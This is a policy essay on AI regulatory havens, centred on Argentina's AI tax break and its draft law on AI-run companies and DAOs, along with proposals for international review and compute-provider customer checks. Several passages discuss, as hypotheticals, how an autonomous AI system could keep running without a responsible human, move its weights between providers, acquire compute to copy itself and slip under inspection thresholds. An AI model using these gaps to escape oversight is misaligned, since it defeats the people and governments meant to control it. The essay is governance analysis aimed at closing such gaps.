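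Havens exist because some governments gain from them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that countries use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to compete. Companies also act strategically, sometimes by trying to shape the rules for their own benefit.

In their account, governments have to trade off two risks, arbitrage and fragmentation. Suppose one country requires a safety test that costs $2 million. If the rule covers only developers based there, some will leave. The country can prevent this by applying the rule to every model sold to its residents, wherever the developer is based. But if 30 countries do the same and each requires a different $2 million test, a developer would have to pay $60 million to sell in all of them and may stay out of the smaller markets. A large company can use either problem in its lobbying, by threatening to leave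 or by asking for a single international standard that suits it.

Lancieri and colleagues expect these pressures to push countries with similar interests into clubs with common rules. They also expect the clubs to struggle because so much money and power is at stake, and they see a pull towards isolationism. FATF began as a club of 16 whose members agreed that they wanted less drug money. Governments have no such shared aim of reducing AI, and some would welcome the business that others drive away.

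### Argentina's offer

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is openly trying to attract that business. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). Visitor logs show that Milei and his aides had met the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle in the preceding months.

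The government is also offering a tax break, the Súper RIGI, which would cut corporate income tax from 25 to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other emerging industries. A data centre with $100 million in annual taxable profit would save $10 million a year, or 1 percent of a $1 billion investment. Investors may care more about how long the deal lasts, given Argentina's history of economic crises. Bertolotti reports in *Diputados aprobó el Súper RIGI* that the tax and currency benefits would last 30 years.

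Patagonia also has open land, cold air to cool the machines, strong winds and, at Vaca Muerta, one of the world's largest shale deposits. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, plans to build a $3 billion data centre in the region and rent it to large technology firms, but has not yet found a customer. Pampa Energía, an Argentine power company, wants to supply gas-fired electricity to a data centre near Vaca Muerta and is looking for a developer. Argentina is still behind its neighbours, which also have cheap land and renewable power and are adding fibre-optic links to American technology companies.

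The tax break passed the lower house but stalled in the Senate, where the government's allies wanted changes. Provincial governors wanted large data centres to generate their own electricity so that households and other firms would not go short, according to M24Digital's *Súper RIGI* (2026). M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026) reported that the government agreed to make the centres build their own substations and to set a minimum share for local suppliers, but on 3 September it still lacked the signatures to get the bill out of committee. Any changes also require another vote in the lower house, according to Lucero Torres's *El oficialismo acepta cambios al Súper RIGI para obtener el dictamen* (2026). The Senate had still not approved the bill in early November.

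Critics doubt that Argentines would gain much. Data centres employ few people, and the incentive does not require companies to reserve computing capacity for local use or to disclose their energy and water use. Alan Rocha Varsanyi of Observatorio Petrolero Sur, an Argentine environmental group, told the Associated Press that companies would export the computing capacity wherever they needed it. If so, most customers will be abroad, and their countries' rules on AI products will still apply. Milei's promise would mainly free companies from rules on what they do inside Argentina, and a later president could withdraw it.

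### The bill for companies without human staff

Argentina could also become a place to register AI companies that use no Argentine data centre. In May 2026 Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that Milei described the bill's main idea, the "non-human corporation", in a *Financial Times* article to which Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, contributed. AI agents or robots would run such a company, and human shareholders would be allowed but not required. Under existing law, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, a company's members must be humans, or legal persons that humans represent.

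The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is less radical than that description. It offers two forms. The first, in Article 14, is the automated company, which can be of any ordinary type but does its regular business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms, without employees. Its name must include the word "Automatizada". It still needs at least one person to found it and contribute money or other assets, but that person can be another company. Because one single-owner company can own another, there may be several companies between an automated company and its nearest human owner.

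The second form is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs largely on software rules and whose members usually hold digital tokens. The draft requires two human roles:

- The **promoter** signs the founding document and gets the DAO registered, and need not be a member.
- The **legal representative** must be a human, and acts for the DAO whenever something requires human intervention. The public registry records each appointment and replacement.

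The articles on DAOs set no minimum number of members, so a DAO with no members might be possible, though a court could read the general rules as requiring at least one.

Parts of the draft would suit an operator who wants little contact with the state. A company could have an electronic address instead of an office, and its members could set its capital at any amount. The registry would have 24 hours to register one simplified type of company after checking the formalities. Officials would need a court order to examine parts of a DAO's software that are trade secrets.

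Nauru's shell banks also had no offices, but Nauru sold secrecy, which this bill does not offer. A DAO's software must ensure that only members who have passed identity checks can hold shares, and the registry can strike off a DAO that breaks this rule. The DAO must also have a technical way to help the authorities identify its beneficial owners. The draft bill bans people from lending their names to hidden partners, although nominees still operate in other places with similar bans.

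### Who pays when an AI company does harm

Accounts of the bill differ most on liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, says a DAO would still need "a human on the hook for its debts", meaning the promoter, but notes that this liability concerns the company's obligations at formation. Article 262 narrows it further. The promoter has unlimited liability only for obligations taken on to set up and register the DAO, and the DAO takes these over after registration, which releases the promoter.

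Suppose a promoter hires programmers for $20,000 to set up a DAO. Until the DAO is registered, the programmers can demand the money from the promoter. A year later, the DAO's software makes a mistake that costs other people $5 million. The DAO is liable but owns only $50,000, so the victims can recover at most 1 percent of their losses from it. The promoter is not liable for the rest merely because of that role. The legal representative pays only if the harm came from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the DAO's statutes or its instructions. A representative who was only careless in monitoring the software would have a good defence, unless another law required closer supervision.

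An automated company is liable in the same way, with its own assets. Article 14 does not require it to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money to cover claims.

Under Article 3 of the draft, a court could also make a company's owners or controllers pay victims if the owners use the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove intent to defraud. But courts would have to apply this exception narrowly, and the victim would first have to find the owner, possibly in another country.

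Daniel Bensusán, a senator and vice-chair of the committee studying the bill, warned that nobody would answer for harm done by such companies, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). This overstates the legal position, because the company would be liable and sometimes its owners would be too. But he could be right in practice when the company has little money and its owners are hard to find.

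The government replies that limited liability makes new industries possible. Milei compares the bill to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Investors could fund voyages because they risked only the money they had put in, and Milei argues that AI systems that make their own judgements in unpredictable surroundings need the same protection. The article also cites a 2023 case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could be treated as a general partnership, where each partner can be personally liable for all the debts. Someone who bought a few tokens could therefore lose far more than the tokens were worth.

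This is a good argument for protecting small investors, but a weaker one for protecting whoever controls the software. The East India Company's shareholders had limited liability, but human directors and captains made its decisions, and a court could at least try to hold them responsible. In an automated company, software makes most of the decisions, and a court cannot fine or imprison software. Compulsory insurance would protect victims without exposing investors to unlimited claims, and it would give insurers a reason to check what the software was doing.

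Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). There is little evidence either way, since few if any companies have operated like this for long. The hearing also raised concerns about state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Other opponents care more about federalism. The senate of Corrientes province, in its *Resolución Nº 14*, asked the province's national senators to protect provincial powers. A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), would also allow automated companies and DAOs, but it puts human responsibility in its title and includes safeguards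 for third parties.

The government's bill stalled after the June hearing. The ruling party revived it on 11 August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that experts gave the committee conflicting advice the following week. In early November, ABC News still described non-human corporations as a proposal. The draft would take effect 180 days after publication, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, nobody could register such a company before June 2027.

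### Which AI work can move

Argentina's two measures would attract different operators. The tax break requires a project of at least $1 billion, so it is useless to someone who rents a single server, but almost anyone would find a company registration useful. How far an operator can exploit a haven therefore depends on the work its system does.

| Work | What it needs | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|
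| Training a large model | Thousands of linked chips and steady power for weeks or months | Free to choose a site at first, then hard to move |
| Serving a large model to the public | Many servers, good connections and paying customers | Can switch between existing data centres, but customers' laws follow |
| Running one autonomous system | One or a few servers and a way to pay | Within hours, if another provider accepts the customer |
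| Running a small model | A good desktop computer | No haven needed |

Distance matters little for most of this work. A signal takes about a tenth of a second at best to travel from Patagonia to New York and back, which someone waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice. The delay matters more for live speech or for controlling a machine. Hospitals and banks may have to keep their records in their own country, in which case an AI service that handles them has to run there too.

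The largest projects are hard to move because they need so much electricity. An eight-chip server uses ten kilowatts, so 10,000 servers need 100 megawatts before cooling, and the operator has to secure a power supply and perhaps build a substation. An owner that has spent $3 billion on a site in Patagonia can't move it to Paraguay when the rules change. The host government can then raise taxes or impose rules it promised not to, which may be why investors want a 30-year guarantee.

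An operator with one rented server has none of these problems, because it can copy the weights to a new provider and restart the system the same day. The operators that could move most easily are therefore also the hardest for a government to notice, and a hidden operator may not need a haven for its chips.

### What a system without a responsible human would need

An autonomous system with no owner would still have to pay for its compute. At $20 an hour, one server costs about $175,000 a year, which the system would have to earn or already have in savings. It could hold cryptocurrency in an unhosted wallet without anyone's permission, but it would have more trouble renting from a provider that required a named customer, a bank account or a signed contract.

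A haven could solve this by giving the system a legal identity. A company can own money, sign contracts and sue a supplier that cheats it. The system would also need the haven's officials to leave it alone after its human founder was gone, and at least one provider, there or elsewhere, to accept the company as a customer.

The Argentine draft would supply only part of this. A DAO could hold assets and do business through software, but it would need a human promoter to register it and a human representative afterwards. If the representative died or resigned, the DAO would have to register a replacement. The draft's special grounds for dissolving a DAO include permanently losing access to its software, but not losing its human representative. The general rules on companies might cover that case. If they don't, a DAO whose representative had died could keep operating and paying its bills automatically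 for some time, with that person still listed in the registry.

This is hypothetical. Argentina has not passed the bill, and the bill would not make AI a legal person. A system in this position would also have to stay profitable, keep its software working and deal with suppliers that might cut it off, all without human help. A more likely early case is an automated company whose human owner is hard to find, a familiar problem with ordinary shell companies.

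## What peer review of national AI rules would look like

No international body reviews countries' AI rules the way FATF reviews their anti-laundering systems. Several people have proposed one, and parts of the job look feasible. Foreign officials could check whether a government licenses and inspects its large data centres and can shut a system down. They would find it much harder to notice a single autonomous system on a rented server, and governments have not yet agreed on what assessors should look for.

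### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave the policing of companies mostly to national regulators. They exclude military AI, where they expect agreement to take longer. The scheme would work like this:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries to do the same.
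2. A group of like-minded countries founds the IAIO, which works with those regulators on minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law.
4. The IAIO checks whether a country has adopted the rules and can enforce them, probably by rating a set of outcomes, as FATF does. It certifies the countries that pass.
5. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
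6. They can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The standards might require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model whose training takes more than, say, a trillion trillion calculations. A company that trains models above a certain size would also need a company licence. A data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence too, and it could not rent the chips to unlicensed firms or projects. The example thresholds are fairly consistent with each other, since 1,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion calculations a second would reach a trillion trillion in about 29 days.

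Trager and colleagues borrowed much of this from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. Under American rules, the Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. An airline can lose its American routes because its home regulator is weak, so it has a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

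Import bans would be harder to apply to AI. An aircraft lands at a known airport at a known time, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a car's designers used a model trained in an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. A ban would also not affect an operator that sells no products, such as someone who uses an AI system to break into foreign computers. Limits on chip exports would affect that operator, but only as existing chips wore out or became too slow.

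A government that punishes another country loses some trade, so each government hopes that others will do it. To address this common weakness of international agreements, Trager and colleagues suggest an optional rule that would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with a haven would lose its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. But if a very large market left the agreement, the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it or drop the condition. Trager and colleagues think the whole agreement might not survive that.

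### Wagman's case for finance as the model

Shlomit Wagman used to chair FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-laundering authority, and later founded Integria AI. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that nuclear arms control, the usual comparison, is the wrong one for AI. Governments ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites, and other countries could verify their tests. Advanced AI, however, is developed by private companies on commercial computers that are already spread around the world. These companies are more like banks, which compete across borders and cannot individually contain the risks of financial crime.

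Wagman would start with broad norms about risks that governments already agree on. Officials would turn these into criteria for real-world results rather than detailed technical rules, which would be out of date within months. Independent panels of experts from government and business would judge companies and countries against the criteria. Those that met them would get market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman thinks this would need an understanding between the United States and China, backed by a wider group such as the G20.

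According to Wagman, the financial system changed behaviour at scale. It did change legislation, but there is no good evidence that it changed laundering. Wagman's preference for results over technical rules is better supported, because FATF itself had to shift its evaluations from laws towards results.

### A forum where companies vote

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a version that relies more on the market. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the G20 in which national regulators would review each other. The forum would not be based on a treaty, partly because American politicians are reluctant to ratify treaties. SCSP expects businesses and investors to avoid countries that do badly, and cites the effect of grey-listing on investment in Pakistan. SCSP would invite China, if only to make a rival Chinese-led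 forum less likely.

Large AI companies would be full voting members. Governments together would have twice as many votes as the companies, and each government's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts. Suppose ten companies qualify, with one vote each, and six are American, three Chinese and one French. The governments would have 20 votes, roughly 12 for the United States, six for China and two for France. The American government and its companies would together hold 18 of the 30 votes. Every other member state would get at least one vote, which would reduce that share, but small countries might still wonder why they should accept the forum's rules.

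| | Trager and colleagues | Wagman | SCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the review | Countries | Countries and companies | National regulators |
| Judges | A new organisation | Independent panels from government and business | Other members |
| Penalty for failing | Import bans and loss of chip exports | Less market access and rising costs | Lost business and investment |
| Role of companies | Help to write standards | May supply experts to the panels | Vote |

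IAIO certification also keeps a country out of the market until it passes, whereas FATF listing leaves a country alone until it fails. If the IAIO could evaluate 20 countries a year, it would need ten years to cover 200, and many would be uncertified in the meantime only because nobody had visited them. Listing would be a more practical way to start on havens because it could begin with the few countries that host many chips or register many AI companies.

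### What the standard could ask for

A country cannot honestly promise that all the AI on its territory is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that it knows of no method that ensures a model always acts as its developers intend, as Faisal reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). FATF likewise cannot ask a country to have no money laundering, so it asks for laws, inspectors and prosecutions.

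Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A standard aimed only at havens could be shorter. It might ask each government to do five things:

- license large data centres and know how many AI chips each one has
- make compute providers identify their customers
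- record a human who answers for each AI company
- be able to stop a dangerous system quickly
- answer requests for help from other countries

Governments that disagree about copyright, bias or political speech could still accept these duties. Even Argentina's draft company law would require DAOs to help the authorities identify their owners.

### Who would do the assessing

Some of the expertise for such reviews already exists in a network of government AI institutes, which was set up in 2024 and has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the institutes mostly know how to test models, and a review of a country would also need lawyers,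 investigators and people who understand data centres. China is not a member, and governments close to China might refuse a team drawn only from the network.

Assessors could also learn trade secrets. Trager and colleagues would limit this by having each country's own regulator inspect its leading companies, while foreign assessors examine the regulator. Where assessors needed confidential information, they could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff sign nondisclosure agreements and let only a few of them see intelligence from national governments. Wagman's mixed panels would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the companies that make them.

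### What an assessor could inspect in a data centre

Trager and colleagues would require a licensed data centre to account for every AI chip it buys from a manufacturer, protect itself against hackers, and report customers who train advanced models or use them for high-risk purposes. An assessor, accompanied by the national regulator, could check several kinds of evidence:

- **Chips.** The assessor compares the manufacturer's sales records with the chips in the building. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register that gives each chip its own number, which would make this easier.
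- **Electricity.** At ten kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 1,000 chips need about 1.25 megawatts before cooling. A site that declares 1,000 chips but draws ten megawatts has something to explain.
- **Customer files.** The assessor picks some at random and checks whether they lead to a real person and a plausible business.
- **The regulator's records.** These should show when inspectors visited, what they found and what the data centre did about it.

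The assessor could not learn from any of this evidence what a customer's software is doing. A large training run is detectable in other ways, because one customer keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks. But a customer could split the work among several data centres with fewer than 1,000 chips each. Trager and colleagues think reports from data centres would help regulators spot this, but data centres below the threshold would not have to report.

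An autonomous system that needs only one server looks much like any other customer. The threshold would also exempt a provider with 125 eight-chip servers, any one of which might be enough to run such a system. Lowering the threshold would cover more providers but give a small regulator many more sites to visit. The customer files are therefore the most useful evidence against a hidden operator, provided the names in them are real.

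### Which results to rate, and when to list a country

Assessors could measure how many data centres a country's inspectors visited, how often customer files identified a real owner, and how long officials took to stop a system in a drill. They could not measure how much harm the country's AI rules prevent, because a country that reports no incidents may have safe systems or may not be looking for incidents. Assessors could also try to rent a server under a false name, with the government's permission but without warning the provider. A government would find this test harder to prepare for than a review of its files, because it would have to prepare every provider.

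FATF gives priority to poorly rated countries with large financial sectors, and an AI body might similarly start with countries that host more than a certain number of chips. That would miss a country with no data centres that registers hundreds of AI companies, so the body would need another trigger, such as repeated refusals to help identify a company's owner. Other governments could report these refusals, but they would have to supply evidence, because nominating a country for review can easily look like a political attack, as FATF found with Pakistan.

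### An invented country with a strict law

Suppose a country called Marenia has a strict AI law that imposes all five duties and allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's revenue. Marenia has two licensed data centres and 300 registered AI companies. The ministry in charge employs two lawyers and no inspectors.

A review of the law alone would give Marenia excellent marks. The assessors then look at the results:

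| Duty | What the assessors find | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| License data centres and count chips | Electricity records point to a third, unlicensed site | Low |
| Identify customers | In a sample of 50 files, 20 stop at a shell company | Moderate |
| Record a responsible human | All 300 companies name one, but 140 name the same lawyer | Low |
| Stop a dangerous system | The law allows 24 hours, but a drill takes nine days | Low |
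| Answer foreign requests | The ministry answered four out of five on time | Substantial |

The unlicensed site draws three megawatts. If cooling takes a third of that, the remaining two megawatts could run about 1,600 AI chips, well above the threshold for a licence. The building might contain only ordinary servers, but no Marenian official has ever been inside. An AI review body that put the burden of proof on the country, as FATF does, would give Marenia a lower rating.

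Marenia is rated low on three of five duties. That is a slightly higher proportion than FATF's threshold of six outcomes out of 11, so under a similar rule it would face further review. It would also fail to get a certificate from the IAIO, which would assess its ability to enforce the law. If Marenia had a year before a public listing, it could hire ten inspectors for $1 million a year. They could visit the third site within a week and repeat the drill within a month. Finding out who really owns the lawyer's 140 companies would take longer, and some of the owners would probably move their companies elsewhere first.

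### Objections and replies

**There is no agreed standard.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split standards. But FATF began with a small group, and Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI body could too. FATF's founders had the advantage of a shared aim, and the closest equivalent for AI may be a short list of duties about records, shutdowns and mutual help, which requires much less agreement than a definition of safe AI.

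Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, thinks coordination is close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Even if both countries joined, their own regulators would inspect their leading companies, and both would have a large say in how the organisation worked. FATF's record is not reassuring, since its criticism did not stop Washington from exempting most companies from the American ownership register.

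But reviews of havens can be useful even if the United States and China don't accept strict reviews of themselves. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop smaller groups from using AI to threaten them. The two powers might therefore back reviews of other countries while resisting real scrutiny at home. This would be unfair, and it would fail wherever one of them wanted to protect a friendly haven, but it might still work against a small haven with no powerful friends.

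**Reviews that take years are too slow for AI.** The American evaluation took about 16 months from the first evidence to the published report, and the usual year of observation before a listing would bring the total to at least 28 months. An operator with one rented server can move the same day. The standard would also become outdated quickly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, after three years a developer could match a model at the licensing threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

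Much of what reviewers rate changes slowly, though. A country without inspectors this year will probably have few next year. Urgent cases need a separate procedure, and aviation again offers one. ICAO can demand information from a country about its safety oversight, and it can flag a "Significant Safety Concern" through its audits. Individual governments can act faster. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner that had left there crashed in the Sinai desert. An AI body could publish an alert when a country refused to stop a dangerous system, and other governments could respond that week.

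**The burden would fall on small states.** FATF grey-listed 22 of Africa's 54 countries during its fourth round, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. Eight were still listed in February 2026, and four of those have since come off. FATF said two of the four, Algeria and Namibia, had completed their plans on time, so countries with limited means can meet such demands. But they had to assign scarce staff to the work, and a ban on chip exports could also stop a poor country from building an AI industry.

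Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could inspect companies on behalf of any country that asked, while the country kept the power to punish them. The country would not have to pay for a full technical agency, and outsiders might trust the results more. Hans Blix, when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to lift inspections, saying that the notice in a lift would be less credible if it said the building's owner had done the check. Richer members could also lend experts. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

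A country with no large data centres could have a much shorter review, limited to its company register and its answers to foreign requests. It should still be reviewed, because even a poor country can afford to become a haven by registering companies for foreigners.

### What governments have begun

In February 2025, the OECD launched the G7's voluntary reporting framework, under which AI developers describe how they identify and manage risks and the OECD publishes their answers. FATF sent its early questionnaires to governments rather than companies.

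In September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. Several of these countries, including Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, are or have been on FATF's grey list. The United States, China and Britain had not signed when Finland published the statement.

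AI companies asked for something similar that week. On 21 September, OpenAI released proposals for international standards, as Curi reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026). Two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council for common ways to measure what AI systems can do and to report incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems for governments to use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

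Britain has the most specific diplomatic plan. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
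- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The experts would check developers, and the announcement does not mention countries reviewing each other. Britain also intends to seek this agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It would therefore be asking other governments to accept guardrails that it had not yet put into such a law itself.

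The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but it may not want them to be compulsory. In October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, although its advice on best practice could later inform formal standards. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) reports that Britain and Canada agreed the same month to share information on AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges could eventually train assessors who know how another country's regulator works.

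Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official said in September that Washington would urge G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The G20 cannot compel any of its members, so Britain would have to persuade the United States to change its position or begin with a smaller group.

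## Who could cut off an AI haven

No company could cut off an AI haven quite the way New York's banks could cut off Nauru. Cloud companies come closest, because they can shut a customer out within minutes. Chip makers have fewer competitors, but the chips already in a haven keep working after deliveries stop. Much also depends on what the haven offers. A country has to import chips if it hosts data centres, but not if it only registers AI companies, which can rent computers wherever a provider accepts them.

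| Supplier | What it can see | What it can refuse | How soon refusal hurts | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | The buyer, unless a reseller hides it | New chips, repairs, software updates | Months or years | Second-hand or Chinese chips |
| Data-centre operators | The tenant, its power use and network traffic | Electricity, cooling, connections | Minutes, if contracts and courts allow | Another site, or a new operator at the same one |
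| Cloud companies | Billing details, type of chip, hours used | Access to rented computers | Minutes | Another cloud company |
| Model developers | Requests and answers, if they host the model | Access to the hosted model | Minutes | A rival's model, or one the user can download |
| Payment firms | Payer, recipient and amount | The payment | When the next bill is due | Cryptocurrency, or another person's account |

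### Chip makers and a two-year cut-off

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Because so few firms are involved, the United States can block sales to a whole country. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can inspect at the border, although front companies smuggle some through.

Chip companies are unlikely to shun a haven voluntarily. A London bank that drops a risky foreign bank may lose only £10,000 a year, while a chip company that turns away an order for 10,000 chips at, say, $30,000 each loses $300 million in sales. A public list might be enough to make banks cautious, but it would probably take a legal order to stop a chip company from selling.

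Even then, the effect would be slow. Suppose a haven has 10,000 AI chips, or 1 percent of the world's computing capacity, and every foreign supplier stops deliveries for two years. Five percent of the haven's chips fail each year, and technicians reuse working chips from broken servers. Computing capacity elsewhere doubles each year.

| | At the cut-off | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 10,000 | 9,025 |
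| Complete eight-chip servers | 1,250 | 1,128 |
| Days to train a model that takes 100 trillion trillion calculations | 289 | 321 |
| Share of world capacity | 1% | 0.23% |

The haven's companies would fall far behind in training large models. A foreign competitor that started with the same 10,000 chips and kept pace with the rest of the world could finish that training run in 72 days. But an autonomous system may need only one server, and the haven could still host more than 1,100 such systems. Even if the lack of spare parts doubled the failure rate, 8,100 chips would be running.

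Those systems might also be more capable than before. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the remaining 9,025 chips could do as much after two years as about 81,000 could at the start. The haven would need access to the newer methods or models, but developers publish many of them.

A threat to withhold chips works better before a country has built data centres. The $3 billion data centre planned for Patagonia could not operate without imported chips, so its investors would want to know about any export ban before construction began. Governments that want to use this pressure therefore have a reason to act early, when they have the least evidence that the country will become a haven.

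### The companies that run foreign data centres

A government can give orders to its own companies abroad under the nationality principle. If an American company runs a data centre in a haven, the US government may be able to order the company to check or drop a tenant, even if the local government would rather leave that tenant alone.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this might be possible. In 2024 the researchers used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry themselves. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of investment. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure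 of computing capacity.

| Who runs the project | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operators outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operators | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these are the expensive ones. Their share of investment is 75 percent among projects with a known operator. Across all projects, it could be from 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators is American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. Some of the projects without a known operator were still planned and had not yet announced one.

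Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48 percent of the rest, Washington could have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the total. They warn that this figure may be too high, because there is little public information on Chinese data centres. Even with a legal claim, Washington may not control data centres abroad, because the host country has its own claim and can tell the operator to ignore Washington.

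The worldwide figure is little help in judging a particular haven. American companies accounted for all the investment with a known operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies for all of it in eight. A country that wanted to resist American pressure would presumably avoid American operators, or at least have a replacement ready. The search was also better suited to finding large national projects than small commercial hosts, which an operator who needs one server is more likely to use.

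If an American company left, the building and perhaps the chips would stay. The haven could hire another operator or seize the equipment. The new staff might struggle with unfamiliar software for a while, but the tenants' work could resume as soon as the servers were back on.

### Cloud companies and customer checks

A cloud company keeps control of the chips it rents out, much as a correspondent bank keeps control of the account it provides. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that this is the main advantage of regulating cloud services over regulating chip sales. A cloud company can limit or end a customer's access at any time, while a seller cannot recall an exported chip or control its use.

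Their proposal adapts the checks that banks make:

1. The US government sets a threshold, measured in total calculations. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model whose training cost an estimated $50 million.
2. The cloud company tracks each customer's use from the chip-hours on its bills, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
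3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the company identifies its directors and beneficial owners, checks them against government registers and asks what the computing is for.
4. The company reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, ties to a country of concern, or a home country on FATF's black list.
5. The government can direct the company to pause or stop the service.

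The fourth step could easily include a list of AI havens. A customer registered in a listed country would then face closer checks everywhere the scheme applied, even if that country's government had never cooperated with anyone.

The scheme should work fairly well for large training runs. A customer that wants thousands of linked chips normally has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team, so the cloud company already knows about the order. The scheme works much less well for an autonomous system. Egan and Heim deal mainly with the compute used to develop models and leave open how to treat the compute used to run them. An operator spending $175,000 a year on one server would take about 285 years to spend $50 million.

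They do suggest combining their scheme with light identity checks on all cloud customers, which would cover that operator too. They also briefly consider an AI system that tries to acquire compute for itself, perhaps to make copies, and propose making sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Argentina's proposed automated companies would weaken this safeguard, because they would be legitimate legal entities too.

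*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records that help investigators trace an incident to a customer, verify some of what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers that break the rules. For example, if a developer claimed to have trained several small models instead of one large one that needed a licence, the cloud company could check that claim against the developer's use of the cloud company's chips.

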